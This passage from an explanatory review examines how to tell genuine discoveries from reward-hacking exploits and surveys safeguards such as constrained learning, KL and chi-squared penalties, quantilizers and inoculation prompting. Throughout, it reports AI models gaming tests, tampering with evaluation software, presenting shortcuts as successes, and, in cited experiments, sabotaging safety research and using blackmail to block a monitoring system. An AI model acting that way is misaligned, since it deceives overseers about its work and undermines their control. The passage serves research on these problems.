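| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 19% |

With the numerical check alone, the Codex version would have appeared to solve 60 problems, and the best model would have ranked third. An evaluator's false acceptance rate depends on its weakest part. The comparison of digits was extremely strict, so the exploits got around the other requirement, that the answer be a formula.

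With both checks in place, the accepted solutions included real discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved six problems that had been open, and GPT-5.4 Pro had also solved three of them. Experts confirmed all six. One is a formula for a constant from a calculation in physics:

I₀ = Γ(¼)² / (8√π) + Γ(¾)² / √π ≈ 1.77425,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. GPT-5.4 Pro's formula agrees with the known value to 140 digits.

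A strict check makes an accepted solution credible without making the problem easier to solve. The best model solved six of the 103 open problems, although all 103 are easy to verify by Wei's standards. None of the six was in the hardest group, where a solution would be a major breakthrough. The tests did not include any GPT-6 model, and Wei's prediction allows for a few more years, so these results aren't strong evidence against it.

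### Where the ratio misleads

The ratio g/(g + e) applies to an evaluator that only accepts or rejects candidates. Many searches instead keep whatever scores highest, so how often exploits occur matters less than how high they score. In Vesper's circle-packing runs, for example, a single exploit outranked every genuine packing.

A poor ratio can also be less of a problem than it looks. Even if there are twenty exploits for every genuine solution, one correction to the evaluator may remove them all if they use the same trick. The ratio doesn't measure how varied the exploits are, which largely determines how much work the corrections take. Variety also matters in training, which may be why the false acceptances in Zhang's experiment did little harm.

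A high ratio of genuine solutions to exploits doesn't guarantee a discovery, because genuine solutions include everything the designer foresaw. A program that passes a sound set of tests is usually an ordinary program. Strict checking keeps exploits out, but a discovery also requires a search that reaches solutions the designer didn't foresee.

Nobody knows *g* in advance for an unsolved problem. If 10,000 attempts produce no genuine solution, *g* could be anywhere from zero to about 0.0003. An evaluator with an *e* of 0.0001 would be right about three times out of four if *g* were 0.0003, but never if *g* were zero.

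## How to tell a discovery from an exploit

The calculations with *g* and *e* assume that somebody can sort accepted solutions into genuine ones and exploits. The difference is whether a solution meets somebody's intent. Looking at the solution alone isn't enough, since the same evolved radio was an exploit for an engineer and a discovery for Bird and Layzell. Checking the specification isn't enough either, because it accepted the radio regardless of what anyone intended.

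Judges can mistake an exploit for a discovery when they have the facts wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the person rating it thought it was grasping the object. The same person would presumably have rejected it if they had seen it from another angle.

### A result that looked like a bug

In 2013, the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna were trying to entangle photons in new ways. Entangled photons share one quantum state, so measuring one determines the result of measuring the other. The entanglement has roughly as many dimensions as there are ways for the photons to match. For example, a pair that can be both red, both green or both blue is entangled in three dimensions.

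After weeks of failed designs on blackboards, Krenn wrote a program called MELVIN. It assembled virtual experiments at random from the laboratory's equipment, calculated the resulting quantum states and reported the interesting ones. It also saved useful arrangements for reuse. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* reports that within hours MELVIN found a design the group had sought for months.

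Krenn then gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions from the combination. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that the program ran for about 50,000 processor-hours and found 21 different entanglement structures. All but one stayed within the expected limit, and the exception had ten dimensions.

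Krenn remembers thinking, "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist." This was a reasonable guess, since simulator errors had let Karl Sims's virtual swimmers reach impossible speeds. But after several days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, Krenn's doctoral adviser, Krenn found a different explanation, which Dharna and colleagues recount. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons, but the program had arranged the experiment so that either the first crystal or the second produced all four, in a superposition of the two possibilities. This gave the photons another way to be entangled, based on which crystal they came from.

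Zou, Wang and Mandel had used the underlying technique in a simpler experiment in 1991. Krenn didn't know about it, and it wasn't in the program's toolbox. But the program had broken no rule, because the limit of nine was only Krenn's expectation.

Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) developed this result into a general method in *Entanglement by Path Identity*. The method overlaps the paths of photon pairs that start out unentangled, so that nobody can tell which crystal a pair came from. Kysela, Erhard and colleagues (2019) built a three-crystal version in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity*. Their three main states matched the intended ones with an average fidelity of 87.5%, where 100% is perfect, and they attributed the shortfall mostly to small misalignments. The experiment confirms the general method but not the ten-dimensional state. The work also revealed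 a link to graph theory, which physicists now use to design other experiments.

Discoveries and exploits both surprise a system's designers, so a surprising result could be either one and is worth investigating. The researchers who searched for ways to shrink a language model's cache were just as suspicious of a score that looked too good, and in their case the score came from an exploit.

### Five tests

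Several tests could help to classify a strange solution, but each has exceptions.

| Test | A case where it works | A case where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The designer would approve on reflection | Move 37 | Erdős problem 124 |
| The solution works outside the test conditions | The evolved radio, which needed nearby computers | Sims's tall creatures, which would fall over anywhere with gravity |
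| It still works after someone repairs the evaluator | The cache rules that kept every token | The cyclic attack on KataGo |
| It achieves the purpose and not only the measure | The boat that circled for points | The fusion controller that strained the machine |
| Somebody can explain it | Krenn's ten-dimensional state | Thompson's tone-detecting circuit |

**Approval** by the designer comes closest to the definition of a discovery, as long as the designer knows how the solution works. But this test requires a designer who can answer. Erdős, for example, is dead, so nobody can ask him which version of problem 124 he meant.

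**Working elsewhere** is easier to check. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gives AI agents a written policy that defines an approach as reward hacking if it "would not work on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment".

Read literally, that would count a lot of honest work as exploits. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft. Solutions scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases the models could see. Models tried to exploit the scoring in only 38 of 2,912 attempts (1.3%), so exploits can't explain most of the drop. An engineer can fit a design too closely to the available examples without cheating, and some of the hidden cases were deliberately different from the visible ones.

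**Repairing the evaluator** is a more direct test when the error is known. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of gaming state whether the behavior persists without the loophole. The cache rules that kept every token fail this test, because their scores dropped sharply once the researchers restored the deleted limit. But someone first has to decide what counts as an error. The original cyclic attack almost stopped working once KataGo had trained against it. That alone doesn't show the attack was an exploit, because any good strategy can fail once opponents learn the answer to it.

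The test of **achieving the purpose** rules out the boat's strategy as a discovery, because the boat outscored human players without finishing the race. The fusion controller is harder to classify, because it kept the plasma stable but the physicists still banned it. One could fairly count keeping the reactor intact as part of the purpose, but then the purpose includes every unwritten condition, and the test only restates the definition.

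**Explanation** shows what a solution depends on, which makes the other tests easier to apply. It can also lead to more discoveries. Dharna and colleagues report that FunSearch's developers noticed a symmetry in one of its programs for building cap sets. When they restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, they got the largest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years. But some exploits, such as the flipped Lego brick, are also easy to explain, and Thompson's circuit works even though nobody can fully explain it.

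Some researchers also ask whether the model meant to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers two signs of intent. Models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and a model that has used an exploit once almost always uses it again. Intent matters for deciding how far to trust a model, but it doesn't help to classify the solution, because falling over was an exploit even though Sims's creatures had no plans.

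### When the goal changes too

All these tests are hard to apply if the designer's intent is incomplete, which Bäuerle and colleagues argue is normal in research. They studied mathematicians using AlphaEvolve and describe *intentmaking*, in which people discover and refine their goals by running experiments and looking at the results. On this view, a strange solution can reveal that the designer has not yet decided what they want.

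This happens less often than it may seem. The fusion controller only exposed an existing condition that nobody had written down. Krenn changed a belief about what was possible and kept the same goal. The six-legged robot is a better example, because its designers had no reason to decide whether walking on its elbows counted as walking until it did so.

If people can revise a goal after seeing the result, they can excuse any exploit by claiming they wanted it all along. One check is to apply the revised goal to other solutions. Someone who accepts elbow-walking because the robot still gets around should also accept a robot that slides on its back, or explain why sliding is different.

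### Legal loopholes

Laws and contracts have the same problem, since a legal loophole satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model rewarded only for outcomes would find loopholes. They simulated 72 sets of rules. For 32 of these, they took real rules and removed the amendments that had closed their loopholes.

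The model read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a strategy. A second model translated the strategy into actions, worked out their effects and calculated a score. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the system added a rule against it, and training continued.

On average, the strategies exploited 61.25% of the weaknesses that the missing amendments had fixed. About 91% of the strategies matched at least one amendment. The amendments are useful labels because they came from outside the experiment, but they are imperfect evidence of the original intent, since lawmakers may also change their goals after seeing a loophole in use.

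In one simulation, the model advised a traveler who was rewarded for reaching a destination cheaply. It suggested booking early, which airlines have no reason to forbid, and *hidden-city ticketing*, in which a traveler books a connecting flight to somewhere farther away and gets off at the connection. The traveler might call hidden-city ticketing a discovery, while the airline would call it an exploit. In most laboratory examples, the person who sets the reward is also the person whose intent matters, but here the reward reflected the traveler's interests and the rules reflected the airline's.

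The simulations also show a weakness in the repair test. In runs of 100 rounds, later strategies often used the same underlying trick, reworded to comply with the new rules. An exploit can therefore continue after a repair that rules out only its earlier wording.

### How accurate the labels are

Studies of gaming usually rely on people, language models or both to label the results. In *hacktrace* (2026), a person reviewed 305 coding attempts without seeing the existing labels, using a language model to help read the code. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Prasad, Anto and colleagues had two language models judge whether agents had exploited shortcuts planted in prediction tasks.

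| Comparison | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| *hacktrace*: human and existing labels, shortcut or not | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| *hacktrace*: human and existing labels, exact type of shortcut | 78.5% | not given |
| Liu and colleagues: two humans, whether a strategy matched an amendment | 83% | not given |
| Liu and colleagues: model judge and final human label | 93% | 0.86 |
| Prasad and colleagues: two model judges, all tasks | 93.6% | 0.87 |
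| Prasad and colleagues: two model judges, most ambiguous task | not given | 0.52 |

Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for chance. If two judges agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by luck, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

In the most ambiguous task, the labels to be predicted were random, so no honest method could do better than guessing. One judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other flagged 21.0%. Two judges flagging runs at those rates would agree 72% of the time by chance, so a κ of 0.52 implies that they agreed on about 87% of the runs. Most of that agreement comes from runs that neither judge had much reason to flag.

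Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Two of the nine disagreements in *hacktrace* involved programs that always returned the same output. The model judge treated this as cheating, but the output was correct for every possible input. In five others, the human reviewer didn't count edits to a test file as shortcuts.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports that people agreed with 91% of its model judges' positive labels, and that the judges caught 86% of the cases people had identified. Both figures pool results from judges that assessed gaming and judges that assessed whether a text openly described the exploit. Cole and colleagues had models read every attempt and counted only findings that people had checked. The human check guards against false accusations, but it can't show how many exploits the models missed.

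Whether a strategy counts as a discovery or an exploit also depends on what the instructions asked for. In one of Prasad and colleagues' tasks, the training and test data came from the same sources, such as the same devices. An agent could therefore look up a device's past average instead of making a prediction from its measurements. This shortcut failed on hidden data from new devices, though it is sensible if the same devices will be used again, and the basic instructions asked only for the lowest error. But unclear instructions explain little of the gaming, since an explicit warning against such shortcuts reduced its rate across all tasks only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

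Asking the model whether its own strategies are exploits is much less reliable. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the trained model flagged only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative. It did better on strategies that raised obvious legal or ethical problems than on those that relied on an ambiguous procedure.

Models can also recognize a shortcut without objecting to it. Six of the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had labeled as gaming. But DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its gaming runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not reduce the gaming rate, which was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it.

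### A boundary or a matter of degree

The high agreement in *hacktrace* suggests that there is often a real boundary between a discovery and an exploit. For example, a cache rule either respects the token limit or doesn't, so one that keeps every token is not a partial success. Reviewers may agree that a solution is an exploit even when they disagree about its type.

Other evidence suggests that the difference is a matter of degree, as in Krakovna and colleagues' spectrum. The model judges in *Incident-Arena* (2026) agreed more on how to rank attempts by suspiciousness than on which category each belonged in. A solution can also be useful even if it meets only part of the intent. When Krenn's group searched for a new type of quantum gate, it deliberately accepted candidates that might not be gates, because scientists could often turn a design that almost worked into one that did.

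Both views can be right, because the line between a discovery and an exploit is only as clear as the designer's intent. People can disagree about what counts as "walk" in a way they can't about "keep at most this many tokens." Everyone already knows that the six-legged robot moved on its elbows, so studying it more closely wouldn't settle whether it was walking.

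## Ways to keep discovery and exclude gaming

A designer who wants new strategies without exploits has to consider which exploits a safeguard removes and which discoveries it also prevents. Both depend largely on whether the safeguard acts on outcomes, the means of reaching them, or the optimizer.

| Safeguard | Acts on | Exploits it removes | Discoveries it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the evaluator | Outcomes | Those that fail the new check | None, unless the new check rejects good solutions |
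| Banning or penalizing actions | Means | Those that need the action | Any that need the same action |
| Staying near a trusted policy | Optimizer | Those the trusted policy rarely produces | Any it produces just as rarely |
| Searching widely, then selecting | Optimizer, then outcomes | Those that reviewers catch | Those that reviewers misjudge or never see |
| Instructions against gaming | Optimizer | Those the model recognizes and avoids | Those the model wrongly takes to be forbidden |
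| Inoculation prompting | What the optimizer learns | None during training, some afterwards | Unknown |

Discoveries that a safeguard prevents are much harder to count than exploits it removes, because nobody sees a solution that the optimizer never found. Several experiments report how well a system performed with a safeguard, but none compares how many new strategies appeared with and without it.

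### Repairing the evaluator

A better check on the outcome can remove exploits without reducing discovery, as the corrected condition did in the example with ten solutions. Designers can add information that the original score lacked by hiding some of the tests, renaming irrelevant details such as the trains and cars, or having a second agent read the code.

*The Verification Horizon* explains why one check is rarely enough. Software tests take little compute and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Language models can judge more of it, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful judges and hard to fool, but they can't score as many attempts as training requires.

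Even a careful repair can leave other shortcuts available. Before training its coding model, the Qwen Team removed later changes from the project histories it gave the model, because those changes could contain the published fix. It also cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but the model still found shortcuts. About 60% of all its attempts passed the tests, compared with 72% of those in which it retrieved material from a published solution. When it tampered with the evaluation software, 41% passed, though it may have tried this mostly on tasks where it was already stuck.

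Some checks also reject good solutions. The team found tests that failed correct programs unless they repeated a spelling mistake from the original program. To filter out such tasks, it built a judge that reads the instructions, the code and the tests. The judge was better at spotting unclear instructions than at spotting tests that didn't match them. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

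Moya and colleagues use audits to steer training. They calculate the change to the model that would most reduce the audited exploits, then remove the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, g + e. Any probability the correction takes from exploits therefore goes to correct answers. Without the second step, the correction at first made both exploits and correct answers less likely in a simulated decision problem. The mathematical guarantee requires the audits to cover every exploit the model might produce, although auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough in the digit task.

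A designer can never be sure that every exploit is gone. If 1% of accepted solutions were exploits, inspectors who checked 300 at random would still have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The inspection also covers only what the current optimizer produces. A stronger optimizer may find exploits that were never in the sample, as each new attack on KataGo did.

### Constraints on actions

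*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. The aim is to find the policy π that

maximizes J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and *d* the most cost the designer will allow. A simpler version turns the limit into a price, λ, and maximizes

J_R(π) − λJ_C(π).

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested the simpler version on a simulated cleaning robot in a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can move, vacuum up one patch at a time, empty the dirt into the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The true goal is to get dirt into the bin, but the reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering a patch raises the reward as much as vacuuming it.

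An agent trained on the sensor's reward covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 1 each time the agent covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended after 40 steps. With the penalties multiplied by λ = 2, covering a patch earned a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2. The new agent covered no patches and delivered two of the four. Both agents had the same final sensor score, 23 out of 24.

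The cost measures the sensor's error exactly in this grid. Any patch that the sensor no longer sees is in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot, so

gain in sensor score = patches delivered + cost.

If the designer stopped every episode before the cost exceeded *K*, the number of patches delivered would be at most *K* below the gain in sensor score. Osei proved this but did not train an agent with such a hard limit. The agent with the penalty raised its sensor score by 3 but delivered only 2 patches. It had covered nothing, so it must have been carrying the third patch when time ran out, although Osei describes its policy as free of abandoned dirt.

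The penalty was probably only one reason for the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. With the penalty, covering no longer increased the agent's reward, but the agent apparently needed the demonstrations to learn the longer route to the bin.

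Osei could write an exact cost because the robot has only six actions and two ways to fool the sensor. If the robot could also turn the sensor to face the wall, the cost would not penalize that. *Correlated Proxies* makes the same objection to constrained learning in general: instead of writing a perfect reward, the designer has to choose the right constraints and weights.

The grid has no new strategy to discover, so it can't show how much a constraint limits discovery. Removing the tokamak controller's access to certain coils also ruled out harmless uses of them, while Sophy found new racing lines despite its collision penalties. AlphaStar's agents became stronger under a moderate cap on their actions. A constraint seems to do the least harm when good strategies don't depend on what it limits.

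### Staying near a trusted policy

A designer who can't list the exploits can limit how far the optimizer moves from behavior that people already trust. For language models, the trusted policy π₀ is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual objective is to maximize

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[R] is the expected reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's answers. The best policy under this objective gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

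π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β).

Suppose the trusted policy produces a brilliant solution once in a million attempts and an exploit just as rarely. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

| β | Brilliant solution | Exploit | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.015% | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 95.8% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

Strengthening the penalty suppresses novel solutions as well as exploits, and weakening it allows more of both. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the trusted policy, whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore helps only if the trusted policy already produces good solutions more often than exploits. Moya and colleagues proved a limit on adjustments based only on the evaluator's verdicts, and that limit also applies to such penalties.

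A penalty on actions can also miss harm that builds up over time. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated program that doses insulin and earns a reward that puts too much weight on saving money. At each step, it gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy would, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. If μ is this frequency for the new policy and μ₀ for the trusted one, the objective is to maximize

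J(π) − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ(μ²/μ₀) − 1.

J is the expected proxy reward, and the sum runs over all situations and actions. The weight λ is σ√(1 − r²), where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and σ is how much the proxy typically varies under that policy. So a proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a smaller penalty.

The χ² penalty is much harsher than KL on behavior that is rare for the trusted policy. If a new policy spent half its time on something the trusted policy does one time in a million, the KL divergence would be about 6 and the χ² divergence about 250,000. But the paper proves that with the χ² penalty, if the penalized objective rises above the trusted policy's score, the true reward has risen as well. The proof applies only if the new policy does nothing that the trusted policy never does.

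In experiments on three of the tasks Pan and colleagues used, the penalties prevented the collapse in true reward. All the rewards below are negative, so figures closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy only | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
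| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and insulin tasks, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, and the best variant in the paper reached 21%. Much better policies existed there, but the penalized agents didn't find them. This shortfall is the experiments' closest measure of lost discoveries, though a better policy isn't necessarily a new kind of strategy. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the best penalty strength for each method, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose it that way.

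### A cap on rare actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit, the *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected score. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. This can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was, so for any hidden cost *c* that is never negative,

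E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[c under the trusted distribution].

A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows what the harm is.

The cap applies equally to good actions. If AlphaGo's one-in-ten-thousand estimate for Move 37 was right, a quantilizer that picked from the top 1% of professional play would choose the move at most 1% of the time, no matter how high its rating. MIRI accepts that such agents would be less likely to find unconventional strategies, "reducing both the benefits and the risks".

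Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly when they act repeatedly, partly because the caps multiply. An agent that picks from the top 10% in each of six separate choices can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as before.

*Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is probably safe even if nobody can vouch for any single apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. An obvious source is a model trained to imitate trustworthy people, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a weakness in using such a model for a KL penalty. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. A policy can then stay close to the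 imitator while taking those actions. The paper suggests an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory.

An online essay, *when to use quantilization*, concludes that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when an action may be far worse than its score suggests but not far better. If both hidden losses and hidden gains are unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If the losses are limited and the gains are not, the designer may do best by maximizing the score.

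Failures in many laboratory searches, such as a bad circle packing or a lost game of Go, do little harm, so the optimizer can search freely as long as somebody checks the result before anyone relies on it. It would be reckless to let an optimizer search that freely on a working fusion reactor.

### Searching for novelty

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that a fixed objective can itself prevent discovery. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes their example of a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends. If evolution scores robots by how close they get to the exit, a robot stuck in a dead end beside the exit beats one that has started on the longer route that leads there. Evolution then discards the second robot, whose descendants could have reached the exit. Stanley and Lehman call such an objective *deceptive*.

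They proposed *novelty search*, which ignores the exit and rewards behavior unlike anything seen before. In the maze, a robot's behavior might be the place where it stops. A common measure of novelty is the average distance to the *k* most similar behaviors among the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, x₁) + … + dist(x, xₖ)].

Once many robots have stopped in the same dead end, stopping there scores low, and the search moves elsewhere. It also keeps *stepping stones*, behaviors that look useless for the goal but lead to useful ones. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) argues more generally that as problems become larger and more complex, it becomes unlikely that any score leads directly to the goal.

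Novelty search has also worked outside mazes. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), groups of simulated robots had to share a resource to survive. Most runs that rewarded survival got stuck at low scores for many generations. Novelty search scored significantly higher, and four or five robots survived in its best solutions. But novelty search scored significantly lower when the researchers added some extra features to the description of behavior. The designer still has to decide which differences in behavior count, and that choice affects what the search finds.

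AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the broadest form of the argument, because it discovered corner sequences that no human had played even though its reward for winning never changed. Self-play may have supplied the stepping stones, since each improvement also produced a stronger opponent. The maze score is deceptive because it gives partial credit for being near the exit. A reward only for reaching the exit would not mislead the robot, but the robot might never earn it.

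Agents can game rewards for novelty too. The Pokémon agent stayed in its starting town because the animated water there kept earning it reward. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) rewards behavior for being unexpected instead of just new, but both methods would reward an agent for exploiting a simulator bug.

*Quality-diversity* methods combine novelty with a score. They sort solutions by type of behavior and keep the highest-scoring one of each type. The six-legged robot's gaits came from this kind of search. A slow but unusual gait could survive because it competed only with gaits that used the feet in the same way.

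This arrangement should also limit the damage from an exploit, because a gait that exploited the speed measure would replace only gaits with the same pattern of contact, whereas a single exploit could take over one of Vesper's islands. An exploit that works with every pattern could still fill the whole collection.

### Selecting afterwards

Neither novelty search nor quality-diversity distinguishes discoveries from exploits, so a wide search needs a separate selection step. Dharna and colleagues argue that researchers can turn an optimizer's surprising output into credible candidates for experiments with well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human judgment. Mario Krenn's search for quantum experiments worked this way.

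A search can return more candidates than reviewers can examine. If it returns 10,000 and only one is a discovery, a reviewer who examines 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. Ranking the candidates first helps only if the ranking is good, and an evaluator that accepts exploits may rank them at the top.

People can also guide the search through *interactive evolution*, in which a person chooses which candidates become parents. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* joins this to novelty search. A person can recognize a promising stepping stone that no score would reward. But a search guided by people's choices can exploit their mistakes, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A final check that the optimizer never trains on avoids this problem, at least until the designer starts changing the search to pass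 the check.

### Telling the model what is intended

Developers can also tell a language model what they intend. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested one form of this, explicit bans, with mixed results. A narrow ban should prevent few discoveries, since it rules out only the method it names. A vague instruction to use only normal methods would cover more exploits but could prevent many discoveries.

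*Inoculation prompting* requests the bad behavior during training and leaves the request out afterwards. The idea is that the model learns to do this when asked and not as a general habit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model, for example, on code that worked only for the given tests, with prompts that requested that kind of code. Prompts that drew out the behavior more strongly before training also protected better against it when used in training, and the training did not substantially disrupt the desired skills.

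The main concern behind later work is that gaming during training may make a model worse in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to exploit coding tasks, then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy tried. With it, the models still gamed their training tasks, but the gaming no longer led to other kinds of misconduct.

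Jose and Stastny got a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter model and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. They hinted at the exploits, and by the end of training the models used them almost every time. The researchers then measured misconduct in other situations, such as a staged office where the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. Models that had learned to game under ordinary prompts behaved worse than before. Models whose training prompt said "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that had never learned to game.

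They also tried to give the model this belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke more favorably of gaming, even when challenged. But it learned gaming faster, and its later misconduct was worse, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to game without the documents. So a model's stated view of gaming was a poor predictor of what it would learn from gaming.

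The evidence for inoculation is mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models used a loophole in nearly every training attempt when the prompt described it, and almost never once the researchers removed the description. But Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against gaming in reinforcement learning. It also reports that, as a side effect, a prompt worded like the training prompt can trigger misconduct even if it means the opposite. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

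Inoculation leaves much of the problem unsolved when the goal of training is to find new solutions. A model that earns nearly all its reward through a loophole gets little practice at the real task, even if it never uses the loophole again. Training still needs an evaluator that rewards real solutions and rejects the exploit.
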